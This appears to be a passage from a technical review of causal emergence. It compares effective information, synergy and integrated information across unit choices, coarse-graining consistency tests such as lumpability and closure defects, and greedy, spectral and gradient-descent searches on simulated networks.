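synergy = EI of the whole system − Σ EI from each unit to the system's next state

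The intervention sets each unit to a random state independently of the others, so the units share no information beforehand. Yang and colleagues prove that the remainder is never negative in systems with discrete states. Unlike Psi, the remainder doesn't require a macro-variable.

In the parity system, the synergy is 1 bit with the two bits as units and 0 with the first bit and the parity, while EI is 1 bit in both cases. If a copy of the parity is added as a unit, setting the units independently makes the parity and its copy disagree half the time. This never happens in the real system, so the modeller has to invent a rule for what follows. EI is 1 bit if both take the original parity's value and 2 bits if each keeps its own, even though the two rules agree on every state the system can actually be in. One-to-one relabelling therefore doesn't change EI, but adding redundant units can change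 it if the analyst treats them as free to vary.

Yang and colleagues also built a network of six on/off units in three pairs, where each pair passes on only whether at least one of its units is on. The network has an EI of 2.43 bits and a synergy of 0.57 bits. Replacing each pair with a single on/off unit that is on if either member is on raises EI to 3 bits and removes the synergy. Keeping one of these pairs but mixing the units of the other two gives an EI of only 1.66 bits and a synergy of 0.39 bits. Yang and colleagues interpret this to mean that good grouping absorbs the synergy into the macro-units.

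The extra EI comes from changing the weights of the interventions, as in the eight-state chain. It equals the lost synergy here, at 0.57 bits, only by coincidence. In a similar network with three units per group, grouping would add 0.46 bits of EI per group and remove only 0.13 bits of synergy.

The synergy can also disappear without any coarse-graining. If the analyst treats each pair as one unit with four states, all 64 microstates remain distinct and EI is still 2.43 bits. But the synergy is 0, because each pair's contribution now counts as that of a single unit. Yang and colleagues prove that merging units in this way can never increase synergy. Two studies of the same system can therefore report different amounts of synergy because one used smaller units.

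### Nodes as states and nodes as variables

The number of states in a network depends on what its nodes represent. Klein and Hoel, including in their survey of real networks, imagine a single walker moving from node to node. Each node is a state, so a network of N nodes has N states. Yang and colleagues treat each node as a variable with its own value. If every node can be on or off, the network has 2^N joint states. A network of 30 nodes therefore has 30 states under the first interpretation and more than a billion under the second.

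Links also mean different things in each reading. If a node links to ten others, the walker follows one of the links at random, so more links mean more uncertainty. If the nodes are variables, the same node can influence all ten at once without any randomness. The walker reading suits something that is in one place at a time, such as a parcel or a web surfer, better than it suits a neuron that sends its signal to many others at once.

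Two small graphs show that the readings can disagree. In the "square", nodes a1 and a2 each link to b1 and b2, which each link back to a1 and a2. In the "pair and loner", two nodes each link to themselves and to each other, while a third links only to itself. Under the variable reading, calculating I(V; V') or EI requires an update rule, which the links don't specify. We consider two rules for nodes with two inputs. Under AND, a node turns on if both inputs are on, and under XOR, it turns on if exactly one is on. The loner keeps its state in both cases.

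| Graph | Reading | Fine EI (bits) | Highest EI after grouping (bits) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Walker | 1 | 1 | None |
| Square | AND variables | 1.62 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Square | XOR variables | 2 | At most 2 | None |
| Pair and loner | Walker | 0.92 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Pair and loner | AND variables | 1.81 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Pair and loner | XOR variables | 2 | At most 2 | None |

On the square, the walker's next step depends only on which pair of nodes it is in now. EI is therefore at most 1 bit, which the fine description already reaches, so no partition can raise it. With AND variables, a pair affects the next state only through whether both its members are on, and a partition that keeps only this distinction raises EI to 2 bits. With XOR variables, only four states can occur after a step, so EI can't exceed 2 bits, which the fine description already reaches.

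The square shows a gain only when its nodes are AND variables, while the pair and loner shows a gain for the walker but not for XOR variables. Both readings are valid, but the walker model describes where something goes next, while the variable models describe how components respond to one another. A gain for a walker on a graph of neurons is evidence about the pattern of connections, and it may not hold for the neurons' activity.

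### Where the system ends

The choice of units also sets the system's boundary, and the same mechanism can look deterministic or random depending on how the analyst treats what is outside. Suppose unit A turns on if exactly one of A and B was on, and B always keeps its state. If the system includes both units, each of the four states leads to a different successor and EI is 2 bits. If it includes only A and the analyst holds B fixed, A either keeps its state or flips it every time, so EI is 1 bit. If B is outside the system and varies at random, A's present state gives no information about its next one and EI is 0.

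*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016) studies a model of cell division in yeast with nine on/off elements that represent proteins. One of them, SK, triggers the process but receives no input from the others. Integrated information (Φ) is 0 for any system with a part that doesn't both affect and respond to the rest. Every system that includes SK therefore has a Φ of 0, though a biologist might well include it because it starts the division. Only systems that leave SK outside, as a fixed background condition, can have a higher Φ.

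### Black-boxing and averaging

A coarse description of grouped units also depends on which units it tracks. Averaging treats all members of a group alike, so it can't distinguish 01 from 10 in a pair of on/off units. Black-boxing can distinguish them because it uses only the state of the output unit, usually after several time steps. If the second unit is the output, the pair counts as "on" in states 01 and 11 and "off" in states 00 and 10.

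Marshall and colleagues argue that averaging suits groups of similar units, while black-boxing suits groups of units with different functions. A neuron, for example, contains synapses, a cell body and the place where the outgoing signal starts. The average state of these parts would mean little, but knowing whether the neuron fires is useful. In their scheme, every unit in a box must contribute to the box's output, and boxes can't overlap.

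One of their examples has three XOR gates, each of which receives the states of the other two through units that copy them with a one-step delay. The system of nine units has a Φ of 0.25. Putting each gate in a box with its two copying units and observing the system every two steps raises Φ to 1.875. Φ rises because pairs of gates now jointly constrain the rest of the system, so cutting the system anywhere disrupts all these constraints instead of just one.

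Black-boxing this network's nine units into three boxes greatly increases Φ but reduces EI from 6 bits to 2. Effectiveness stays at two-thirds because the maximum EI also falls, from 9 bits to 3.

Φ also depends on the size of the boxes. Marshall and colleagues built a network of 55 NOR gates, which output 1 only if all their inputs are 0. Φ is 0.453 for the individual gates, 0.080 when they are grouped into 20 boxes that act as AND or OR gates, and 2.333 when they are grouped into five larger boxes that act as majority gates. Most other groupings give a Φ of 0, often because there is no single time step over which all the boxes affect one another. Someone who tried only the 20-box grouping would conclude that grouping lowers Φ.

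### Choosing units by a principle

Integrated information theory offers a way to choose the units instead of assuming them. In 2016, Hoel and colleagues showed that averaging could raise Φ in small networks of logic gates, and Marshall and colleagues then extended the comparison to black boxes. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a general method for systems that contain macro-units.

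*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that the correct units are the ones that give the whole system the most integrated information. In a brain, the candidates could range from regions and neurons down to atoms. Each macro-unit must also have more integrated information than any subset of its parts. Otherwise, the theory's proponents argue, an analyst could "make something out of nothing" by building an integrated system from units that are not integrated themselves.

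This removes some of the analyst's freedom, but the result still depends on the measure. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) revises the measure and revisits an earlier example with two units. If both units are on, each is on at the next step with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, each is on at the next step with probability p, or very slightly more if only the other unit is on. The candidate macro-unit is the pair, which counts as "on" only if both units are on. The earlier work used p = 0.05, and the macro-unit scored higher than the two separate units. Under the revised measure, the macro-unit scores higher only if p is above 0.096, so at p = 0.05 the two separate units score higher.

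The revision adds a requirement that a system should have real alternatives open to it. Consider a single unit that stays in its present state with probability p, where p is at least one-half. Its integrated information is highest, at 0.427, when p is 0.744, and falls to 0 when the unit never changes. EI is highest, at 1 bit, in that same fully deterministic case. The two measures can therefore be highest for different units in the same system.

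This is a serious objection to treating the selected units as a discovery about the system. Mayner and colleagues could reply that the measure isn't arbitrary. The theory starts from claims about the essential properties of conscious experience and derives requirements for physical systems from them. They revised the measure to match those requirements more closely, so on their view the new result corrects the old one. The reply is a good one for someone who accepts the theory's starting points, but it gives much less reason to use the same units in a study of, say, gene regulation.

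The principle also requires a list of micro-units, since every macro-unit is a group of them. Groups can't overlap, so a search that starts from the two bits of the parity system can never reach "first bit and parity", because the parity depends on both bits. Marshall and colleagues have a good reason for ruling out overlap, because otherwise one could interpret almost any physical system as carrying out any computation. But the rule limits the principle to groupings of the original units, which are only some of the possible descriptions.

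The theory requires units to respond to the previous state independently of one another, and only one of the two descriptions of the parity system meets this requirement. The two bits, for which Psi is 1 bit, do not meet it, because each is random but together they have to preserve the parity. The first bit and the parity, for which Psi is 0, meet it because the first bit is random and the parity persists.

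Requiring that units respond independently doesn't settle every case. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, the first bit's next value is the present parity and the second bit is random. A companion measure to Psi takes how well a coarse variable predicts a single unit and subtracts the sum of the units' separate predictions. For the parity, the result is 1 bit when the units are the two bits, and 0 when they are the first bit and the parity. The units within each set respond independently of each other, so the analyst has to choose between the sets on other grounds, such as which quantities an experimenter can physically set.

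## Mathematical analysis of which macro-partitions are legitimate

Even with the micro-units fixed, most macro-partitions describe a system poorly. These partitions usually score low, but a coarse matrix can score well and still make false predictions. Some researchers therefore argue that a partition should pass a separate test before anyone compares its score with the fine description's.

### Coarse interventions with more than one meaning

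Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argued in detail for such a test in *Causal Emergence*, which critiques Hoel's 2017 paper. One of their objections is that setting a system to a group of microstates can mean several different things.

They use the example of total cholesterol, which includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Suppose raising LDL by some amount adds 10 percentage points to a person's risk of heart disease, and raising HDL by the same amount removes 10. Both changes raise total cholesterol equally, but averaging their effects gives zero, which is wrong for both.

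Experimental data wouldn't remove the ambiguity. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a case in which patients who maintain a medium total cholesterol level are 20% less likely to develop heart disease. This result doesn't show what effect a medium level has, because patients can reach it with different mixtures of LDL and HDL.

Averaging is often harmless. An ordinary drug trial, for example, averages over patients who respond differently to the same drug. With total cholesterol, however, we average over different treatments. As a referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper explained, causal models assume that an effect depends on the value of the cause, not on how someone set that value.

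The same problem arises in the eight-state chain with the groups {1 to 6} and {7, 8}. The standard recipe gives a 4/7 chance of staying in the second group, which is wrong for both of its states. The score depends on how the intervention puts the system in that group:

| How the intervention sets the group {7, 8} | Chance of staying in it | Coarse EI (bits) | Change from the fine EI |
|---|---|---|---|
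| Always through state 7 | 1/7 | 0 | −0.54 |
| Through either state equally often | 4/7 | 0.15 | −0.39 |
| Always through state 8 | 1 | 0.69 | +0.15 |

Another referee found the cholesterol example unconvincing. If LDL and HDL have opposite effects, merging them produces a variable with little causal power, so a search for the highest EI shouldn't select it. This reply works for the partition above, which loses EI under equal weighting, but not for every system.

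Suppose we add a leak to the eight-state chain, so that state 7 moves to state 8 half the time and otherwise to one of the seven wandering states at random. The fine EI is now 0.57 bits. Grouping states 1 to 7 and leaving state 8 alone raises it to 0.81 bits, the highest value for any partition. The coarse matrix gives the group a 1/14 probability of moving to state 8, but the actual probability is 1/2 from state 7 and zero from the other six states. In this case, maximizing EI selects a partition whose interventions are seriously ambiguous.

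### Predictions over more than one step

Eberhardt and Lee also object that coarse-graining and stepping forward in time do not commute, meaning that the order of the two operations affects the result. An analyst can coarse-grain the one-step matrix and apply it twice, or run the fine system for two steps and then coarse-grain. Yuan and colleagues express the requirement that the two methods agree as an equation, which does not always hold:

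coarse(T) × coarse(T) = coarse(T × T)

It fails for the grouping of states 1 to 6 and 7 to 8. According to the coarse matrix, a system that starts in the first group is there two steps later with probability

(6/7) × (6/7) + (1/7) × (3/7) = 39/49 = 0.80

The true value is 6/7, or 0.86, because a wanderer is equally likely to be in any of the seven wandering states after every step. The coarse matrix's long-run predictions are worse. It implies that the system spends three-quarters of its time in the first group wherever it starts, but the actual share is 6/7 if it starts as a wanderer and zero if it starts in state 8.

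The error comes from averaging states 7 and 8 again at each step. A system that has just arrived from the first group can only be in state 7, but the coarse matrix gives states 7 and 8 equal probability. Eberhardt and Lee say both of their objections arise from such averaging and from the uniform distribution, which they consider extraneous to the system.

Ambiguous interventions don't always lead to wrong predictions. In the leaky chain, a system that stays among the seven wanderers is equally likely to be in any of them after each step. If the intervention also sets the system to each of the seven equally often, the coarse matrix is correct for any number of steps.

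A partition can also raise EI while making false predictions. For example, suppose a system has sixteen states. It moves at random among the first fourteen, always goes from state 15 to state 16, and never leaves state 16. Grouping the first fifteen states raises EI from 0.54 to 0.82 bits. The coarse matrix gives the system a 1-in-15 chance of leaving this group at every step, so it should leave within ten steps about half the time. In fact, the system never leaves if it starts in any of the first fourteen states.

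| Chain and partition | Same effect from every member? | Correct over two steps? | Fine EI (bits) | Coarse EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state, {1 to 7} and {8} | Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 1 |
| Eight-state, {1 to 6} and {7, 8} | No | No | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Leaky, {1 to 7} and {8} | No | Yes | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Sixteen-state, {1 to 15} and {16} | No | No | 0.54 | 0.82 |

In the sixteen-state chain, moving state 15 into the group with state 16 gives 1 bit and correct predictions. A full search would find this better partition, but an analyst who tried only the partition in the table would report a gain of 0.28 bits from a misleading model.

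### Exact lumpability

A partition is lumpable if all members of a group have the same chance of moving to each group. For any two groups A and B, the sum

Σ over j in B, of T(i, j)

must be the same for every state i in A. The choice of member then makes no difference to which group comes next, so coarse interventions are unambiguous and the weights inside a group don't matter. The coarse matrix is also correct for any number of steps.

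In the original eight-state chain, 877 of the 4,139 coarser partitions are lumpable. Of these, 876 keep state 8 by itself, and all of them raise EI. The remaining one puts every state in a single group and has an EI of 0. Hoel's result for this chain therefore still holds when partitions are required to be lumpable.

The strict rule does change the result for the leaky chain. States 7 and 8 must each stay alone unless all states form one group, which rules out the partition with the highest EI. The largest available gain falls from 0.24 to 0.13 bits. The best remaining partitions have four groups, with states 1 to 6 split into two. There are 31 ways to make that split, and they all tie because those six states are interchangeable. A strict rule can therefore exclude a simple partition that predicts well under equal weighting and leave the analyst to choose arbitrarily among tied alternatives.

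Lumpability doesn't guarantee a gain either. In the system of two blocks, the partition that merges one block and leaves the other intact is lumpable but lowers both EI and effectiveness.

### Testing consistency with random walkers

Klein and Hoel, in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, use a more forgiving test. They release random walkers on the original network and on the coarse one, and compare where the walkers are likely to be at each later time:

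inconsistency = Σ over times t, of D(coarse distribution at t ‖ fine distribution at t)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 only if they are identical. To make the distributions comparable, Klein and Hoel start the walkers with equal probability on each node that remains ungrouped. They track the probability of each of those nodes separately and combine the probabilities of all the grouped nodes into one.

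This makes the calculation fast enough to use during a search, but it checks the groups only indirectly. A walker never starts inside a group, so the test can miss differences between the group's members. If the partition leaves no node ungrouped, as when states 1 to 6 form one group and states 7 to 8 form another, the walker has nowhere to start.

Klein and Hoel ran the test on 1,000 simulated networks of 25 to 35 nodes, weighting the members of each group by how often a walker visits them in the long run. Only 4 networks still diverged after 1,000 steps. For real networks, they rejected a group only if it was inconsistent at step 500.

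These results are weaker evidence for the groupings than they seem. Long-run weighting makes walkers cross between groups at the same average rate in the micro and macro descriptions. If both settle into fixed long-run frequencies, those frequencies must agree, even for a partition that mixes unrelated nodes. A coarse network can therefore pass a check at step 500 even if it mispredicts the first few steps, which are the ones that matter for EI because EI measures a single step.

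### Weighting the members of a group

Klein and Hoel replace each group with a single macro-node, whose members they weight equally, by incoming links or by long-run visits.

A small network shows the difference. Node 1 leads to node 2, node 2 to node 3, and node 3 back to node 1. Node 4 also leads to node 1, but nothing leads to node 4. The analyst groups nodes 2 and 4 into one macro-node. With equal weights, the macro-node leads to node 1 half the time and node 3 half the time. With either of the other weightings, node 4 has no influence, so the macro-node always leads to node 3.

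The two unequal weightings differ if we add a fifth node that has no incoming links and leads to nodes 2 and 4 equally often. Weighting by incoming links then gives node 4 a quarter of the weight, while weighting by long-run visits still gives it none, because no walker ever returns to node 5.

| Description | EI with four nodes (bits) | EI with five nodes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1.50 | 1.65 |
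| Nodes 2 and 4 grouped, equal weights | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Nodes 2 and 4 grouped, weighted by input | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| Nodes 2 and 4 grouped, weighted by long-run visits | 1.58 | 1.50 |

In the four-node network, changing only the weighting turns a loss of 0.37 bits of EI into a gain of 0.08 bits. In the five-node network, all three weightings lower EI, but weighting by long-run visits raises effectiveness from 0.71 to 0.75, while the other two lower it.

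The weighting also affects whether the partition passes the walker test. In the four-node network, walkers start on nodes 1 and 3 and never reach node 4. With long-run weights, the coarse network reproduces their movements exactly and passes. With equal weights, it fails because walkers sometimes move from the macro-node straight back to node 1. Both versions would fail if the test also started a walker on node 4.

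Some groups need a macro-node with memory. Suppose the network is just the three-node loop, and the analyst groups nodes 1 and 2. A walker that enters this group always spends two steps there, but an ordinary macro-node gives it an even chance of leaving at each step. Klein and Hoel divide the macro-node into a part that receives walkers and a part that sends them on one step later. This restores the correct timing, but in the three-node loop it also restores the original number of states, so the coarse description is no simpler. In a larger group, two parts could replace many nodes.

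### Causal closure and closure defects

Lumpability requires the present group to contain everything relevant to predicting the next one. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) instead allows predictions to use a coarse process's whole past. The paper compares such a process to a program adding two numbers, where the result depends on the numbers and not on the details of the transistors that store them.

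Rosas and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a coarse process can be self-contained. Informational closure means the coarse process's past predicts its future as well as the fine system's past does. Causal closure means interventions on coarse variables are enough to guarantee particular coarse outcomes. Computational closure concerns whether the coarse level contains its own processing.

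To study these properties, they group histories in two ways. The first groups the coarse process's own histories by what they predict about its future. The second groups the fine system's histories by what they predict about the same coarse future. If the fine histories allow better predictions, they contain information about the coarse process's future that its own histories lack.

The three-node loop with nodes 1 and 2 grouped satisfies informational closure. An observer who sees only the groups can tell from the recent past whether the walker has spent one step or two in the group, and so can predict the next group. But the partition isn't lumpable, because node 1 leads to a node in its own group and node 2 does not. As a result, the usual coarse matrix makes the coarse process look partly random, even though it is fully predictable from its past.

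In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) use category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, to treat such conditions separately from the score. They require a coarse-graining to be admissible, do more than rename things and improve a chosen property before it counts as emergence. Consistency alone is too weak a requirement, since collapsing all the states into one satisfies it.

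To measure approximate consistency, they define a closure defect, which compares two calculations from the same starting point. One lets the fine system take a step and then coarse-grains the result. The other coarse-grains the starting point and then applies the coarse dynamics. The defect is the largest distance between the two results over a chosen set of starting states or distributions.

If distance is the difference in the probability of being in a given group, the eight-state chain with states 7 and 8 grouped has a defect of 3/7, or 0.43. The coarse matrix gives a 4/7 chance of staying in that group, while the true chance is 1/7 from state 7 and 1 from state 8. The leaky chain with the seven wandering states grouped has the same defect, because state 7 leaks with probability 1/2 and the coarse matrix gives 1/14. However, the coarse matrix's predictions for the leaky chain are correct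 for any number of steps if the seven states start out equally likely.

The defect depends heavily on the choice of starting points. If they include only equal mixtures of each group's members, the defect is 0 for every partition, because the standard method of building the coarse matrix uses those same mixtures. A claim that a partition is "approximately consistent" therefore means little unless the analyst states the chosen starting points, distance and tolerance.

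Liu and Zhang note that the original theory maximises a quantity that does not include this defect. They also describe later work that requires macrostates to predict microstates to a certain accuracy, and argue that a usable coarse-graining needs both kinds of error to be small. If accuracy means identifying the exact microstate, a strict threshold would exclude the best partition of the eight-state chain, because knowing only that the system is in one of the seven wandering states gives a one-in-seven chance of identifying which one.

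### Replies from the theory's defenders

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel applies a much stricter walker test than the earlier one. He starts a walker on each state and rejects the partition if the micro and macro scales differ at any of the next five steps. This is equivalent to requiring exact lumpability, because if the first step agrees from every state, the partition is lumpable and all later steps agree too.

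For the systems in that paper, the test resolves Eberhardt and Lee's objections about ambiguity and time. It is less practical for real data, because two members of a group will almost never have exactly the same estimated chances of moving to another group. If applied literally, the test would reject nearly every partition except the one that merges everything.

Researchers who work with data therefore need to set a tolerance for inconsistency, and a looser tolerance admits more candidate partitions. Hoel suggests that large, structured systems may always have some scale with an effectiveness near 1, especially if the analyst relaxes the consistency requirement. If so, a high score is weak evidence of special structure unless the analyst also reports how inconsistent the partition is.

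Jansma and Hoel drop the requirement and report that it made little difference, but they don't show the comparison. This is plausible for some of their examples. In their system of two separate four-state cycles, the only coarse partition that contributes is exactly lumpable, because no state ever leaves its cycle. But it isn't true in general. In the leaky chain, requiring lumpability reduces the largest gain in effectiveness from 0.62 to 0.23.

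Another response is to keep ambiguous variables and be explicit about what they leave out. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) develops "projected abstractions", which treat the lost detail as part of the unobserved influences on the system. Total cholesterol could then remain a variable, with the unknown mixture of LDL and HDL as a source of uncertainty about its effects. This makes the model well defined, but its predictions still depend on how common each mixture is.

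### Should each scale have its own interventions?

Lumpability removes the need to choose how to weight the states within a group, but not the need to choose how often to set each group. The best partition of the eight-state chain is lumpable, yet its entire gain in EI comes from setting the two groups equally often instead of in a seven-to-one ratio.

Alternatively, the coarse description can inherit its weights from the fine one. No partition can then raise EI, because grouping cannot add information. For the four partitions in the earlier table of chains, inherited weights give 0.54, 0.12, 0.37 and 0.21 bits, none of which exceeds the corresponding fine value. Comolatti and Hoel found the same limit when they compared causal measures. Causal emergence appeared in every condition except overall EI with weights taken from the system's natural behaviour.

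Hoel defends separate weights with the light-switch argument, and also replies that effectiveness can rise even with inherited weights. It rises with inherited weights in three of the four partitions, including the sixteen-state one, whose predictions are false. Effectiveness therefore depends less than EI on changing the weights, but it cannot replace a consistency test.

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel defends equal weighting by comparing it to a randomised A/B test, such as one that shows each version of a web page to half the visitors. The comparison supports intervening instead of just observing, but it doesn't fully support equal weights. Changing the weights changes EI, whereas showing one version of the page to 90% of visitors would make the estimated difference between the versions less precise without changing the quantity being estimated.

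One referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper agreed that the equal weights are arbitrary and that much of the theory depends on them, but saw nothing wrong with using them to study a mechanism. On this view, the theory suits questions about what a mechanism could do, while other measures suit questions about what a system actually does. This seems right, and it means that a gain in EI for a brain's connections doesn't show that the brain's usual activity carries more information.

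*A Law of Emergence* (2025) gives a separate argument for equal weights inside each group. It recommends the intervention that sets the coarse variable to the desired value while leaving the microstates as random as possible, on the grounds that any other choice would add arbitrary detail. Yang and colleagues use the same rule. But the resulting weights depend on the list of microstates. If the analyst split state 7 into two states that behave identically, the group {7, 8} would have three members, and the weight on state 8 would fall from one-half to one-third.

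### What a real intervention would do

An intervention on a group can have a mathematical definition even if no one can carry it out. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, argue that interventions on many coarse variables are poorly defined from the start. For example, many policies affect a country's gross national product, and it is unclear which count as interventions on that variable alone.

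Their example of air temperature is closer to the problem of grouping. The temperature at a sensor is usually almost the same as the average for the surrounding region, so either can stand for "the temperature" in passive observations. Heating only the air around the sensor makes the two differ, but it has almost no effect on tomorrow's weather, while warming the entire region would have a significant effect.

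Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose defining causal structure in terms of a starting set of elementary actions. The weights within a group would then depend on which actions are available. In the eight-state chain, if an experimenter could reach the group {7, 8} only by pushing the system into state 8, they would have a reason to put all the weight on that state. The grouping would then raise EI by 0.15 bits instead of lowering it by 0.39.

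With this approach, the result still depends on the analyst, who has to decide which actions are elementary. But that decision is easier to check than the assumption of a uniform distribution over microstates. For instance, someone who stimulates a brain region can record how often the stimulation produces each pattern of activity and use those frequencies as the weights.

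## Algorithm comparisons on simulated networks

A network of 150 nodes has far too many partitions to check them all, so analysts use search algorithms that examine a tiny share of them. Two searches can therefore return different partitions. Simulated networks are good for testing this because analysts can generate many of them and change one setting at a time.

Most of the comparisons use networks grown by preferential attachment. Nodes join one at a time, and each new node links to m existing nodes, choosing a node that already has k links with probability proportional to k^α. If m is 1, the network is a tree, with no loops. When α is 0, every existing node is equally likely to gain a link. When α is 1, the network is the classic "scale-free" network, in which most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. Above 1, links concentrate further on the most-linked nodes, until the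 network becomes a star, with one hub and every other node attached to it as a leaf. The nodes are the states of a random walker.

### What a search should find

For some simple trees, one can work out EI by hand. Klein and Hoel derive it for a star of N nodes:

EI = (1/N) × log2(N) + ((N − 1)/N) × log2(N/(N − 1))

This equals h(1/N), the same formula as for the chain with one fixed state. Grouping all the leaves leaves two states that alternate with certainty, so EI rises to 1 bit. The same idea works for trees with two hubs, if each hub's leaves form one group and the hubs stay separate:

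| Tree with 150 nodes | Fine EI (bits) | EI with each hub's leaves grouped (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path (no hubs) | 6.24 | | |
| Two linked hubs with 74 leaves each | 1.10 | 1.95 | 0.85 |
| Two linked hubs with 138 and 10 leaves | 0.46 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| Star | 0.06 | 1 | 0.94 |

The tree with unequal hubs gains the most. In its fine description, 138 of the 150 nodes lead to the large hub, so the next state is nearly always the same. In the coarse description, the small hub and its leaves are two of four equally weighted macrostates. As in the eight-state chain, the gain comes from changing how often the interventions select each group.

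This probably helps explain the main result in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*. Klein and Hoel found no higher scales when α was below 1 and the largest gains when it was between 1.5 and 3. Above 3, almost all the nodes ended up in one group. A network with one dominant hub and some smaller ones can gain more than 1 bit, which is the limit for a pure star.

### Greedy merging

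Klein and Hoel used a greedy search, which keeps any merger that raises EI, without considering later mergers. It takes the nodes in random order. For each one, it lists the nodes that link to it, the nodes it links to, and the other nodes that link to those same targets. It tries merging the node with each candidate in turn. If it keeps a merger, it adds the new member's neighbours to the list. When no candidates are left, the search moves on to the next node, and it doesn't reconsider nodes already in a group.

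For a network of n nodes, computing a coarse network and its EI takes on the order of n² operations. The search may have to check every pair of nodes, so the total can grow as n⁴. Storing intermediate results reduces this to n³.

The tree with two equal hubs shows how such a search can go wrong. Grouping the leaves of both hubs raises EI from 1.10 to 1.95 bits, but grouping the leaves of only one hub lowers it to 0.30, because the other hub's 74 separate leaves then dominate the average. A search that grows one group at a time therefore can't group all the leaves of the first hub. EI rises only slightly, to 1.102 bits, when nine of the 74 leaves are grouped, and the next merger lowers it. The search then moves to another node, so the leaves of one hub can end up in several groups that depend on the random order.

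A search that accepts only improvements can also fail at the first step. Jansma and Hoel's system of two separate four-state cycles has an effectiveness of 0.76. Merging any two states lowers it, to 0.72 at best, so the search would stop before merging anything and report no gain, even though merging each cycle into a single state gives an effectiveness of 1.

The branching search in Jansma and Hoel's work avoids this problem. At each stage it considers all pairs of groups and picks the few best mergers (three by default). It follows each one by repeatedly making the best available merger until everything is in one group, even when the score falls along the way. On the two cycles, making the best merger at each step changes effectiveness from 0.76 to 0.72, 0.69, 0.75, 0.67, 0.59 and finally 1. The drawback is that the search has to follow every path to the end.

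### Spectral clustering

Griebenow, Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Finding the right scale of a network*, proposed a search that considers the whole network at once. It uses the eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which are patterns of values over the nodes that the matrix rescales without otherwise changing. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. The search has five steps:

1. Find all the eigenvectors and drop those with an eigenvalue of 0. The dynamics erase these patterns in a single step, and they correspond to overlap between nodes' destinations.
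2. Multiply each remaining eigenvector by its eigenvalue. Each node now has a list of coordinates, one from each eigenvector.
3. Compare every pair of nodes by the angle between their coordinate lists (cosine similarity). If two nodes are not on each other's list of neighbours in the greedy search, set their distance to infinity.
4. Group nodes that are close together, using a standard clustering algorithm called OPTICS.
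5. Repeat the grouping for a range of distance thresholds and keep the partition with the highest EI.

The star is an easy case. Its only nonzero eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The first eigenvector has the same value at every node, and the second has one value on the hub and the opposite value on the leaves. After weighting, every leaf has the coordinates (1, 1) and the hub has (1, −1). The leaves coincide, and the hub is at a right angle to them, so almost any threshold gives the best partition.

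In less regular networks, the best threshold varies by network and is hard to predict, so the algorithm scans a range of thresholds. It uses the eigenvectors only to generate candidate partitions, then selects the one with the highest EI. Griebenow and colleagues found that using all the nonzero eigenvectors worked significantly better than using only a few of the largest, which is common in similar methods.

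### Gradient descent on soft memberships

Gradient descent improves a solution through many small adjustments, so it needs a score that changes smoothly. A partition doesn't allow this, because a node is either in a group or not. Griebenow and colleagues therefore let each node belong partly to every group. If x(i, g) is an unrestricted number for node i and group g, the node's membership of that group is

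m(i, g) = exp(x(i, g)) / Σ over groups h, of exp(x(i, h))

A node's memberships add up to 1. The algorithm computes the EI of the blended coarse network, calculates how a small change in each membership would affect that EI, and adjusts all the memberships in the direction that raises it. If the process converges, each node ends up in a single group.

The starting values have to be random. If every node belonged equally to every group, all the groups would behave identically and EI would be 0. This is its minimum, so the slope would be zero and the algorithm would have no direction to follow. Different random starts can lead to different partitions of the same network, and the result also depends on the size and number of steps.

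### Do the searches agree?

Griebenow and colleagues compared the three methods on preferential-attachment networks of 150 nodes and of other sizes. The greedy and spectral searches found similar gains, though the spectral search found slightly more as the networks grew. Gradient descent found smaller gains and performed worst when α was below 1, where there is little gain to find. They also tried an evolutionary algorithm but left it out of the results because it was much slower and less successful.

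The greedy search and gradient descent took longest on networks with intermediate-scale structure, where the exponent α is between 1 and 2, and slowed down sharply around α = 1.5. The spectral search took about the same time at every α and was faster by several orders of magnitude.

These results are good evidence that the spectral search is more practical, but weaker evidence that either search finds the best partition, because nobody knows the highest possible EI for networks of this size.

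Similar gains also don't show that the searches found similar partitions. Griebenow and colleagues compared runtimes and gains, but not how far the partitions overlapped. In the 150-node star, dividing the 149 leaves into any ten groups gives an EI of 0.44 bits. Two searches that ended with ten groups of leaves would therefore have identical gains, even if few pairs of leaves were grouped together in both. A measure such as the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of nodes that two partitions treat alike and corrects for chance, would show how similar the partitions are with little computation.

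The two searches may also agree partly because both ignore pairs of nodes that aren't on each other's neighbour lists. Griebenow and colleagues justify this by stating that merging such a pair can't raise EI, but it sometimes can. Suppose that eight of 32 nodes lead to node a, eight lead to node b, and each of the other 16 leads to a separate node of its own. Take one node that leads to a and one that leads to b, neither with any incoming links. Merging them with equal weights raises EI from 3.50 to 3.52 bits. This is still a poor grouping, and there are good reasons to exclude it.

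The partition also affects later measurements of the network. Griebenow and colleagues ran the spectral search on 40 networks for each exponent. They report that, in the coarse networks, walks are less random, nodes are more central and, above an exponent of about 1.5, paths are much shorter. Some of this follows from grouping alone. In a 150-node star, most pairs of nodes are two steps apart. After the search groups the leaves, only two nodes remain, one step apart, so global efficiency (the inverse of the average path length) roughly doubles.

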